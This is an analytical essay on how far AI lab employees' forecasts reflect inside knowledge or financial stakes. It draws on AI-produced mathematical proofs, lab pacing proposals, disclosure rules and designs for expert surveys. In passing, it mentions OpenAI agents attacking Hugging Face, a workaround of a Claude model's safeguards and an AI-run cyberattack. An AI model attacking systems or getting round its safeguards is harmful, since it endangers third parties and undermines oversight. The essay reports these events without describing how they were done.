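Hassabis's year and a half ended in July 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents running on a model that the public could not use produced the solution in 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step, took another 17 hours.

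Hassabis was therefore roughly right about AI, although he was wrong about his own project. People who distrusted him had good reason to doubt the deadline, but those who raised their forecasts for 2040 because of his claims did better. The assessment by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute looked badly out of date within 15 months, even though he had no AI company to promote.

The OpenAI case also shows how little there may be for insiders to know. Mint dates the start of the project to 28 August. An OpenAI employee who answered a survey in July could have known that the new model was very good at mathematics, but nobody at the company had a proof. For the proof itself, the inside lead was three days, and even that leaked a little. According to Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, rumours about the proof's origins were circulating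 among mathematicians before the announcement. (OpenAI denied all the allegations.)

#### Is the proof right?

The Navier–Stokes problem has probably been resolved, but mathematicians have not finished checking. The European Mathematical Society said in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), two days after the announcement, that the problem "may finally have been resolved". The Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", and called its evaluation "deliberately unhurried".

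On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result could be correct while the published explanation is unreliable.

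On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a competing paper claiming that a fluid can break down with nothing pushing it from outside. This is a stronger claim than OpenAI's, whose proof involves an outside force. OpenAI says its proof settles two of the statements in the Clay Institute's formulation. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

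The Clay Mathematics Institute's latest official statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), still refers to "claims" that the Navier–Stokes problem has been settled and announces no prize. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing a BBC report, adds that people have not verified OpenAI's proof with the same confidence as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

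There is stronger evidence for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also a Millennium Prize Problem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day after Alpöge released it. They checked its steps and whether the code states the actual Riemann hypothesis. So the LEAP experts who gave high probabilities will most likely be right even if the Navier–Stokes proofs are flawed.

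Outsiders were surprised again in November. After OpenAI's announcement in September, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. Alpöge's proof came on 20 November. He used an internal version of Claude, and colleagues who knew what it could do might well have given a higher probability.

If private evidence matters in the way the arithmetic suggests, lab employees should have their largest advantage on questions like this one, which are settled within weeks or months, and a much smaller advantage on the date of AGI. The Millennium case fits this, but it is only one case, and people remember it because something dramatic happened. A fair test would need a list of every time a lab leader said a result was close, including the forgotten ones.

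### How being close can mislead

Lab employees see more evidence than outsiders do, but they see it as participants in the work. A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 showed how badly people can judge AI's effect on their own work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

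The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after doing the work they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI had increased it by 19%. Of the outside experts METR asked for predictions, economists expected a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Both groups were far off, and the experts' field made almost no difference in this case.

The trial was small and its tools are long out of date, so we can't use it to judge whether AI slows anyone down now. A follow-up that METR described in early 2026 suggested a speed-up. But METR didn't trust the size of the estimate, because some developers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI, and others left out tasks they wanted to use it for. The experiment was losing the people who found AI most useful, which probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was.

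The developers' misjudgment is the finding from the first trial that still holds. They had first-hand experience of every task but got the direction of AI's effect wrong. A lab employee who says that AI has doubled their output is relying on the same kind of impression. The impression may be right, but a thousand colleagues sharing it would not count as a thousand independent measurements, because whatever misled the developers in the trial could mislead all of them.

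Insiders also misjudge how soon things will happen. Transformer notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in early 2025 that AI could be writing all code within a year. In May 2026, Claude was writing a little over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, one of the companies where the prediction should have come true first. Erdil erred in the other direction. He told Transformer in 2025 that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on its own, although his own start-up was trying to automate that work. Amodei's prediction was too early but closer to what happened.

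No lab employee sees the whole field, and few see all of their own company. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard that Alpöge and Buckmaster might have solved a Millennium problem. According to the International Business Times, their result at that point concerned a related but different set of equations. OpenAI learned this only when it proposed a joint announcement, after its own agents had finished. Its staff knew more than the public about their own model but had only a misleading rumour about Anthropic's work.

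Something similar probably happens between teams. If a lab has 20 research teams, each with a 10% chance of a striking success this year, the typical team won't have one, but the chance that at least one team will is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Everyone will talk about the team that succeeds, so an employee who judges the company's progress by colleagues' excitement will overestimate it. An employee who judges by their own stalled project may be too pessimistic.

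Even the person closest to a result may not be able to explain it. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him on parts of the Riemann proof, and he conceded that his summary of those parts might make no sense. He had the proof before anyone else, but he still needed the Lean community to verify it.

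## What each group stands to gain, and what it is free to say

Lab employees who know more than the public often own shares in the company whose progress they describe. Other experts have a stake in grants, students or rival products. The table shows who is likely to gain overall when people believe each of two common claims about AI.

| Group | If people believe advanced AI is near | If people believe AI is dangerous |
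|---|---|---|
| Lab employees with shares | Gain, because investors expect larger profits | Unclear: new rules could cost their company sales, but could hurt its rivals more |
| Safety-funded researchers | Usually gain, because their work looks urgent | Gain |
| Academics without ties to a lab | Often lose, because students and funders look to the labs | Gain if they study the dangers, otherwise little effect |
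| Sceptics with a rival product | Lose, because investors prefer current methods | Lose if new rules also cover their product |

### Shares, grants and start-ups

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, put Anthropic's value when it went public at about $1.5 trillion. At that value, a speech by the chief executive that raised the share price by 0.1% would make shareholders $1.5 billion richer, including $2,000 for an employee with $2 million in shares. If the same employee exaggerated in an anonymous survey of 339 experts, the share price wouldn't move. Ordinary lab staff therefore have almost no financial reason to lie in a survey, although their shares can still bias what they believe.

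Sounding alarming can also cost a lab money. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after hearing of a way around Fable's safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, objected that the supposed workaround was just to ask the model to fix some code, and that other models easily found the same weaknesses. The shutdown was still in force a week later. Lab employees who fear this kind of response have a reason to play down what their models can do.

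Safety-funded researchers depend on donors who think the risks from AI are urgent, which should push the researchers towards shorter timelines and stronger warnings. Many were probably worried before they were funded, since donors look for people who already agree with them, but funding can sustain a belief it didn't create. A researcher who takes a safety grant out of conviction and later has doubts may need to find other work, while a colleague who stays convinced can carry on. Funding can also create pressure towards longer timelines, since a ten-year project is harder to justify if AI is forecast to overtake people in three.

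Some of the donors also own part of a lab. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article, points out that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two major funders of AI safety work, invested in Anthropic. Their investments make it hard to say what they would want their grantees to conclude about the company.

Academics compete with the labs for talent and standing. If students believed that labs would soon automate AI research, fewer would start a five-year doctorate in it, so professors have an incentive to doubt that automation is close. But some academics take grants, computing credits or early access to models from the labs, and may hesitate to criticise them. The best argument for trusting academics is that tenured professors keep the same salary even if they are wrong about AI. Doctoral students don't have that protection, and are probably affected more than professors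 by the ridicule some academics described to Field and colleagues.

The best-known industry sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The company builds "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves from cameras and other sensors, whereas large language models learn mainly from text. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes a lecture in Paris that September in which LeCun said language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence and presented his own architecture, JEPA, as more promising, a view that could make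 him a great deal of money if investors share it.

LeCun can reply that he held this view before he had a company to promote. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes the advice he gave students while at Meta, "don't work on LLMs". Meta was building large language models, so he was arguing against part of his employer's strategy, although his own research group was already working on world models.

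LeCun is less willing to accept that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is sincere in his views. In November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, so that governments would ban open models and leave Amodei in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's statement in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

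Others who play down the dangers or the pace of AI sell chips or books. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs and also sells chips to the companies that build language models, so it can profit whichever method wins. It has a clearer stake in regulation, since more companies running models means more customers for chips. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that in July 2026 Nvidia joined Microsoft, Meta and others in a letter that presented openness as the path to safety. Narayanan co-wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, which would look worse if progress proved fast. But people who predict catastrophe sell books too, and royalties from either kind of book are tiny compared with a billion-dollar start-up.

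### Lab leaders ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. This complicates the simple story that labs exaggerate their progress to attract investors and resist anything that would slow them down. Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help, and wanted governments to seek a wider agreement that would include authoritarian states. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

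The essay only partly contradicts the simple story. Amodei gave two main reasons for slowing down. One was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Investors would be happy to hear that progress is so fast, so only the request to slow down needs another explanation.

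#### Taking Amodei at his word

Amodei may be sincere about the risks of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on them to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised an earlier Amodei essay for doing too little about the dangers and for being unfair to people who worry more, but called it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also believes Amodei's worries are sincere, but notes that other readers saw them as marketing ahead of the share sale.

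Before Amodei asked for coordinated pacing, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had told the labs that it was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) put online on 4 September. State lawmakers have their own stakes, such as votes and attention, but no obvious interest in raising Anthropic's share price.

When lab employees made a similar appeal in July, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "They could just stop." The usual answer is that a lab that stops alone loses its position without slowing anyone else, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there are two labs, and each values the outcomes as follows (the numbers are invented):

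| | The other lab slows down | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
| This lab races | 4 | 2 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. But both labs would rather slow down together, for 3 each, than race together, for 2 each. A sincere lab in this position would keep racing and lobby for a rule that binds everyone, but so would an insincere lab that wanted the rule for other reasons. We can therefore infer very little about Anthropic's motives from the fact that it kept building models.

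#### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's critics think that large labs want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The charge is regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains control of the rules, or of the people who enforce them, for its own benefit. According to Townhall, David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of trying to form a cartel and said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". LeCun had already alleged regulatory capture in 2025, when Anthropic published a warning about a cyberattack carried out largely by AI.

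Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in the New Indian Express, points to an answer the economist George Stigler gave half a century earlier, that as a rule an industry acquires regulation and benefits from it.

The mechanism is plausible. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, or $200 million a year. That is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but twice the annual revenue of one that takes in $100 million. Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier companies, so a small start-up might never face such a bill, but a company about to catch up with the frontier would. Townhall adds that the September essay proposes audits, which are a fixed cost, and doesn't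 mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more.

The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* makes almost the opposite accusation, that Amodei may be trying to pre-empt government regulation by offering oversight that the industry controls. Both could be true, because Anthropic might want rules strict enough to burden its rivals and lenient enough to suit itself. But if self-interest can explain strict and lenient proposals equally well, the content of the proposals is poor evidence of self-interest.

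The two readings make different predictions about when Amodei became worried and what he would give up. His work on AI risks in 2016 can't have been a plan to protect a company he co-founded in 2021. He has said, in a post that Hot Air quotes, that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If time horizons double every four months, six weeks of progress lengthens the tasks a model can do by about 27%. The delay would be a real sacrifice if the model was otherwise ready to train, but only Anthropic knows whether it was.

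Musk's support doesn't fit the capture theory well, because his company trails Anthropic and OpenAI and would gain little from freezing the companies' current ranking. But his whole endorsement was "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to anything.

Some critics' objections don't depend on Amodei's motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning the race. Amodei's motive is also weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research, since he could be right or wrong about that whatever his motive. METR's estimate is better evidence, provided that METR is independent. The American Conservative disputes METR's independence, alleging that it gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder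 Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties are a conflict of interest but not evidence of bias, and METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration.

### What staff may say

Until 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose a lot of money for criticising the company. In May of that year, Vox revealed that departing employees had to promise never to disparage OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign the agreement and told the New York Times that about $1.7 million was at stake. After the Vox report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from their agreements.

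Terms like these can suppress criticism of every kind. Someone who left because they thought OpenAI was reckless had a reason to keep quiet, and so did someone who thought the company was exaggerating its progress. The agreements probably made former staff sound more favourable to OpenAI than they were, but it's much less clear that they made public timelines too long or too short.

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published a letter that became known as "A right to warn". Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, were current or former OpenAI employees, according to the New York Post (2024). Six signed anonymously. The signers asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks or retaliate against people who spoke out, and to support an anonymous system for raising concerns with regulators and the public. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from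 voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves, The Hill reported. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

The formal rules have improved since then. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, protects certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't give staff a general right to tell journalists what they know.

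Confidentiality remains a bigger obstacle to judging lab employees' forecasts than any ban on criticism. An employee may be free to say that AGI will arrive by 2029 but not to describe the training results that persuaded them. The public then can't tell whether a confident forecast is based on undisclosed evidence or on no evidence at all.

#### The letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, many lab employees were willing to sign a public statement about the risks of their work. The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. A copy of the list made that day had 1,134 signers: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

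Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, and their staff made up 76% of the signers. These employees may have been more worried than those at Google and Meta, or they may have found it easier to sign something their employer supported. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Meta employees who agreed with the letter had to decide whether to contradict their chief executive in public.

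About 24% of the signers were anonymous, compared with almost half in 2024. The list also gives anonymous signers' employers, so it would be easy to check whether people at Meta hid their names more often than people at Anthropic. If they did, that would be some evidence of social pressure at work, although Meta had too few signers for a precise answer.

Seventy signers left public comments, and their views differed widely. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests at Meta, expected superhuman AI within 3 to 10 years. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that badly planned pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt at it to be methodical. Some signers criticized their own employers. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google,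 worried that his company was contributing to a race that made a catastrophe much more likely. At least a few lab employees evidently feel free to say such things under their own names.

### People who leave

Former employees sometimes speak more bluntly than they did before they left. Jacob Coxon signed the July letter under his own name while he was at Anthropic. It warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. On 8 September, Coxon announced that he had resigned because the industry was "gambling with our lives".

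Perhaps he had thought so all along and felt free to say it once he had left. He could also have changed his mind, since METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in late August. Or his opinion may have stayed the same, but he could word his resignation announcement to suit himself, which he couldn't do with a petition that a thousand people had to accept. Comparing a person's public statements before and after leaving can't separate these possibilities.

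Leaving a lab doesn't make someone disinterested. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that alarm about AI has become a route to fame and political influence. It also reports that Coxon withdrew from a planned event with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a surprising choice for someone seeking attention. Townhall notes that Coxon received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Others leave for a competitor. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's attitude to safety when he resigned in 2024, then joined Anthropic, where he still worked when he signed the July letter. His criticism may well have been fair, but anyone who repeats it now should mention where he works.

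The most serious problem is that the people who speak out after leaving are not typical of those who leave, let alone of those who stay. In an invented lab, 5% of the staff are deeply alarmed about AI. Each year 20% of the alarmed staff leave, and half of those who leave speak out. Among everyone else, 10% leave each year and only 1% of the leavers make any public statement about the subject. The fraction of all staff who leave and speak out is then:

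$$\text{alarmed: } 0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.5 = 0.5\% \qquad \text{others: } 0.95 \times 0.10 \times 0.01 \approx 0.1\%$$

About 84% of the former employees who speak in public are alarmed, although only 5% of the staff were. A journalist who interviewed all of these speakers would be badly misled about opinion inside the company. Any opinion that leads people to quit dramatically could be overrepresented in the same way, whereas a researcher who leaves because they find language models disappointing will usually just start another job.

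Such cases can still show whether a view exists among insiders, and they can reveal specific facts, as the reports about OpenAI's exit terms did. It is also informative when a departure changes nothing, as sometimes happens. LeCun's opinion of language models was the same at Meta as it is at AMI Labs. But a Turing Award winner can contradict his employer much more safely than a junior engineer can.

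Field suggests that an American government AI centre hear from people who stay by holding regular anonymised interviews with researchers at the leading companies. This would give the government a picture of staff opinion that doesn't depend on who has resigned recently, though it would miss anyone who declined to take part.

### Who pays for the surveys

Open Philanthropy supported both of the main surveys of expert opinion, and Murphy and colleagues also thank an individual donor, Craig Falls, for helping to pay for LEAP. A funder that has spent years warning about AI has an interest in whether experts agree with those warnings.

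A funder would struggle to change what 339 people type into a form, but could much more easily influence who is invited. LEAP sought prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and somebody had to decide who those were. A funder could suggest names or choose a research team whose contacts lean one way. LEAP's surplus of respondents with ties to effective altruism isn't evidence of such influence, because it came from who agreed to take part.

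The choice of answers on offer can matter as much as the choice of people. Karger and colleagues offered three scenarios, and people who are unsure how to divide 100% between such options tend to drift towards an even split. Suppose a respondent privately gives rapid progress a 10% chance but settles halfway between that and an even split:

| Scenarios in the survey | Even split gives rapid progress | Respondent gives rapid progress |
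|---|---|---|
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 33% | 22% |
| Very slow, slow, moderate, rapid | 25% | 17.5% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid, very rapid | 50% (both rapid scenarios) | 30% |

The respondent's private view is the same in every row. A funder who wanted a striking figure could get one without anyone lying, by asking for one more scenario at the fast end.

Background figures can have a similar effect. LEAP told its experts that generative AI was assisting with 2% of American working hours. The source of that figure later revised its estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030, 18%, is nine times the figure they saw but about four times the revised one. Some might have given a higher forecast if they had started from 4.1%. This looks like bad luck with a draft paper, but it shows that an apparently neutral detail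 can make the expected change look twice as large.

Publishing a survey involves choosing which results to include and which to put first. LEAP's reports leave out separate results for staff of the leading labs and for people with ties to effective altruism, the breakdowns most relevant to the funder's own community. Small samples or respondents' privacy could be innocent reasons for the omission.

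The published findings don't look like ones that a funder worried about AI would have ordered. LEAP's summary stresses that the median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the labs do, which is more useful to people who think the warnings are premature. But a result can disappoint a funder and still be biased in its favour if even more sceptical experts were never invited. The simplest check would be for someone with the opposite stake, such as a chip maker or an investor in AMI Labs, to pay for a survey that puts the same questions to a new list of experts.

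## Survey designs that separate interest from information

A survey that only compares lab employees with professors can't separate knowledge from self-interest, because many lab employees have both inside information and company shares. Researchers need to survey people who have only one of these, or people for whom one changes while the other stays the same. Economists have come close to this in studies of currency forecasts and central banks. Hardly anyone seems to have tried it with AI experts, although new agreements between the labs and outside evaluators should make it easier.

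### Stakes that point in opposite directions

Suppose two groups are about equally well informed but would profit from opposite outcomes. If each group leans towards the outcome it would profit from, self-interest is a better explanation than knowledge. The economist Takatoshi Ito found two such groups in Tokyo. Japanese exporters earn dollars, so they gain when the yen falls, while importers pay in dollars and gain when it rises. In *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* (1990), Ito reported that exporters expected a weaker yen than other forecasters did and importers expected a stronger one, which he called "wishful expectations".

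His data came from the Japan Center for International Finance, which telephoned currency specialists at 44 companies twice a month. The companies included nine exporters, five importers and six trading companies, as well as banks, insurers and securities firms. No answers were missing, so refusals to reply can't explain the result.

The working paper behind the article, Ito's *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations* (1988), splits each forecast into three parts:

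$$s_{jt} = f(I_t) + e_j + u_{jt}$$

Here $s_{jt}$ is company $j$'s forecast at time $t$, $f(I_t)$ is the forecast that public information supports, $e_j$ is the company's lasting tilt towards a weaker or stronger yen, and $u_{jt}$ is noise. If the tilts average out to zero across the 44 companies, subtracting the average forecast removes the public information:

$$s_{jt} - \bar{s}_t = e_j + (u_{jt} - \bar{u}_t)$$

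Averaging this difference over 51 surveys gives an estimate of the tilt. Ito didn't need to know how the forecasters used the news, as long as they all used it the same way.

| Forecast period | Exporters' forecast of the dollar minus importers' | Average forecast of the yen's rise | Actual average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 3 months | 1.4 points | 1.4% | 6% |
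| 6 months | 2.3 points | About zero | 12% |

Ito thought it unlikely that exporters knew something importers didn't, because most important currency news is public. The tilt in exporters' forecasts was also fairly constant, and they reacted to recent movements in the exchange rate much as others did. Private information would more likely have made them expect a weaker yen in some months and a stronger one in others.

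Ito's data can't show whether the exporters believed their forecasts. They might have used them to try to weaken the yen, but each was only one of 44 respondents, and the survey kept their identities secret. Ito also suggests that the exporters' specialists may have repeated something close to the internal exchange rate that Japanese companies set for their accounts, which was sometimes tilted slightly to encourage the sales department.

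The table also shows that the effect of self-interest was small compared with the overall forecasting error. At six months, exporters' and importers' forecasts differed by 2.3 points, while the average forecaster was wrong by about 12 points, so correcting every forecast for the forecaster's line of business would have left most of the error.

#### Central banks and bond-buying

Economists have also compared research findings by employer. After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks bought large amounts of bonds to stimulate their economies, a policy called quantitative easing. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of its effects by 116 economists at central banks and universities. All the central-bank papers found a statistically significant effect on economic output, but only half of the academic papers did. Central-bank papers also reported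 larger effects and used more positive language in their abstracts. The gap was about the same among papers published in journals, so differences in quality probably don't explain it.

Fabo and colleagues then tracked the careers of the central-bank authors. They converted job titles to a six-point scale and recorded the first change in rank after each paper came out. An estimate one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain of about half a rank, or half the step from economist to senior economist. Research heads at 24 central banks also reported that management always reviewed papers before release at 38% of the banks and often did at another 21%.

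The comparison with Germany's Bundesbank is the most useful but also the weakest statistically. The bank's leaders opposed quantitative easing, so an economist there had reason to find that it did little. Studies with Bundesbank authors found smaller effects on output than academic studies did. If central bankers found large effects because they understood the policy better than professors did, the Bundesbank's economists should have found them too.

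Selection could still produce all of this. Economists who believe in government intervention may choose central banks, and sceptics of bond-buying may have been drawn to the Bundesbank. Academics are not a neutral baseline either, since journals are more likely to publish papers that find an effect. Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek later re-examined the comparison, and *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence* (Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues, 2023) revisited whether the original claim still held. Someone could make the same comparison for AI by collecting every study of how much AI speeds up programmers, sorting the studies by the authors' employers and tracking the authors' promotions.

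#### Asking lab staff about their own lab and a rival

An AI survey could ask staff at two labs whether each lab will reach some goal, such as a given benchmark score by a given date. These answers are invented:

| | Chance that Lab A succeeds | Chance that Lab B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of Lab A | 60% | 45% |
| Staff of Lab B | 50% | 55% |

Staff at each of two labs rate their own lab 10 points higher than the other lab's staff rate it. General optimism about AI can't cause this, because it would raise a person's ratings of both labs. A real difference in quality between the labs can't cause it either, because both groups are judging the same two labs.

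The 10 points still reflect both interest and information, because people know more about their own lab. To separate the two, the survey should also ask about events that would hurt the lab, such as a security breach, a missed release date or a test result that delays a product. Self-interest should make staff overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Good information should move their estimates closer to what happens, in either direction.

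Surveys can also ask about AI achievements with no commercial value. If lab staff are also more confident than professors that AI will decipher an ancient script by 2030, their shares are unlikely to explain the difference. They may have different priors or have seen a better model. These questions need careful selection because labs may still benefit from publicity for results they can't sell, such as the mathematical proofs they have recently publicised.

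No published survey of AI experts appears to have used this design. It also works better for events in the next year or two than for the arrival of AGI, because staff at all the labs have much the same stake in AGI. The people with the opposite stake mostly run companies founded on the belief that current methods will fail, so their interest is hard to separate from their opinion.

### Access without shares, shares without access

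Karger and colleagues compared employees of AI companies with academic economists. These two groups differ in access to private evidence, share ownership and training all at once. A more informative survey would add two groups: outside evaluators, who can see a lab's private evidence but own no shares in the company, and former staff, who may still own shares but no longer see the evidence. All four groups would give the probability that AI will do most AI research by a given date. The percentages below are invented.

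| | No shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| No current access | 28% (academics without ties to a lab) | 33% (former staff) |
| Current access | 42% (outside evaluators) | 50% (current staff) |

Among people without shares, those with access answer 14 points higher (42 minus 28). Among people with shares, the difference is 17 points (50 minus 33). Holding shares adds 5 points for people without access and 8 for people with it. Averaging the two differences for each factor splits the 22-point gap between current staff and academics into 15.5 points for access and 6.5 for shares.

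Owning shares might matter more for people with access to internal evidence, because that evidence is often ambiguous and leaves more room for wishful thinking. In real data, though, a difference as small as 5 versus 8 would probably be noise.

Former staff don't perfectly represent people who hold shares but lack inside information. Someone who left in March knows roughly what the lab knew in March, so private information accounts for a little of the group's 33%. This makes the effect of shares look too large and the effect of access too small. A survey could limit the problem by including only former staff who left more than a year ago, because outsiders have usually learned the same information by then.

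Selection is harder to deal with. Labs choose their evaluators, and people who want to become evaluators tend to be worried about AI already. If evaluators expected fast progress before they got access, the 14-point difference partly reflects their earlier beliefs. Former staff may have left because they had doubts, or because they were alarmed. Asking everyone to recall what they believed before they got access would help, although people misremember their old opinions in ways that suit their current ones.

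There are also very few evaluators. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* put METR's team inside Anthropic at six people. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing six evaluators with 200 academics would reliably detect a gap only if it were at least about 29 points, twice the 14-point gap in the example. Detecting the 6.5-point effect of shares would take about 116 people in each of the four cells. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for AI, and there are currently too few evaluators to fill their cell.

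### People who change jobs

Comparing people with themselves removes differences that existed before they took the job. A survey could ask the same experts the same question every few months and wait for some of them to change employers. The usual model is called a fixed-effects regression:

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta L_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is person $i$'s forecast at time $t$, and $L_{it}$ is 1 if that person works at a lab at that time and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ captures the person's fixed traits, such as lifelong optimism about technology, and $\lambda_t$ captures news that shifts everyone's forecasts. The effect of working at a lab is $\beta$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise.

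This is close to Ito's equation, with $\alpha_i$ in place of his $e_j$. But no exporter in his survey became an importer, so $e_j$ included the effect of being an exporter or importer along with everything else about the company. Job changes make it possible to separate the two.

Suppose some academics give an event a 30% chance before joining labs and a 45% chance a year later, while colleagues who stay at their universities go from 28% to 36% over the same year. The estimate of $\beta$ is the movers' 15-point increase minus the stayers' 8-point increase, or 7 points.

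The estimated effect of changing jobs is correct only if the movers' beliefs would have changed as much as the stayers' if they had not moved. But a professor who becomes convinced in the autumn that AGI is close may join a lab in the spring because of that belief. The model controls for long-standing beliefs, but it would count this new one as an effect of the job. Researchers who have several forecasts from before each move can look for this problem by checking whether the future movers' forecasts were already rising faster than everyone else's.

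The model also assumes that public news affects everyone equally, which is doubtful when people interpret the same benchmark result differently. Respondents have to keep answering after they change employers, which the new employer may not allow.

The 7 points combine private evidence, shares and social pressure. Following people as they leave can help separate these three, because they don't end at the same time.

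| Cause of the higher forecast | After leaving the lab but keeping the shares | After selling the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Gap fades over some months as the public catches up | No further change |
| Shares | No change | Gap shrinks |
| Social pressure at the lab | Gap shrinks soon after leaving | No further change |
| Prior beliefs | No change | No change |

Real cases will be harder to interpret. People often sell shares because they have changed their minds about the company, and an opinion formed under pressure can remain after the pressure ends. Still, if a former employee's forecast stays the same after both leaving and selling, the shares probably aren't influencing it.

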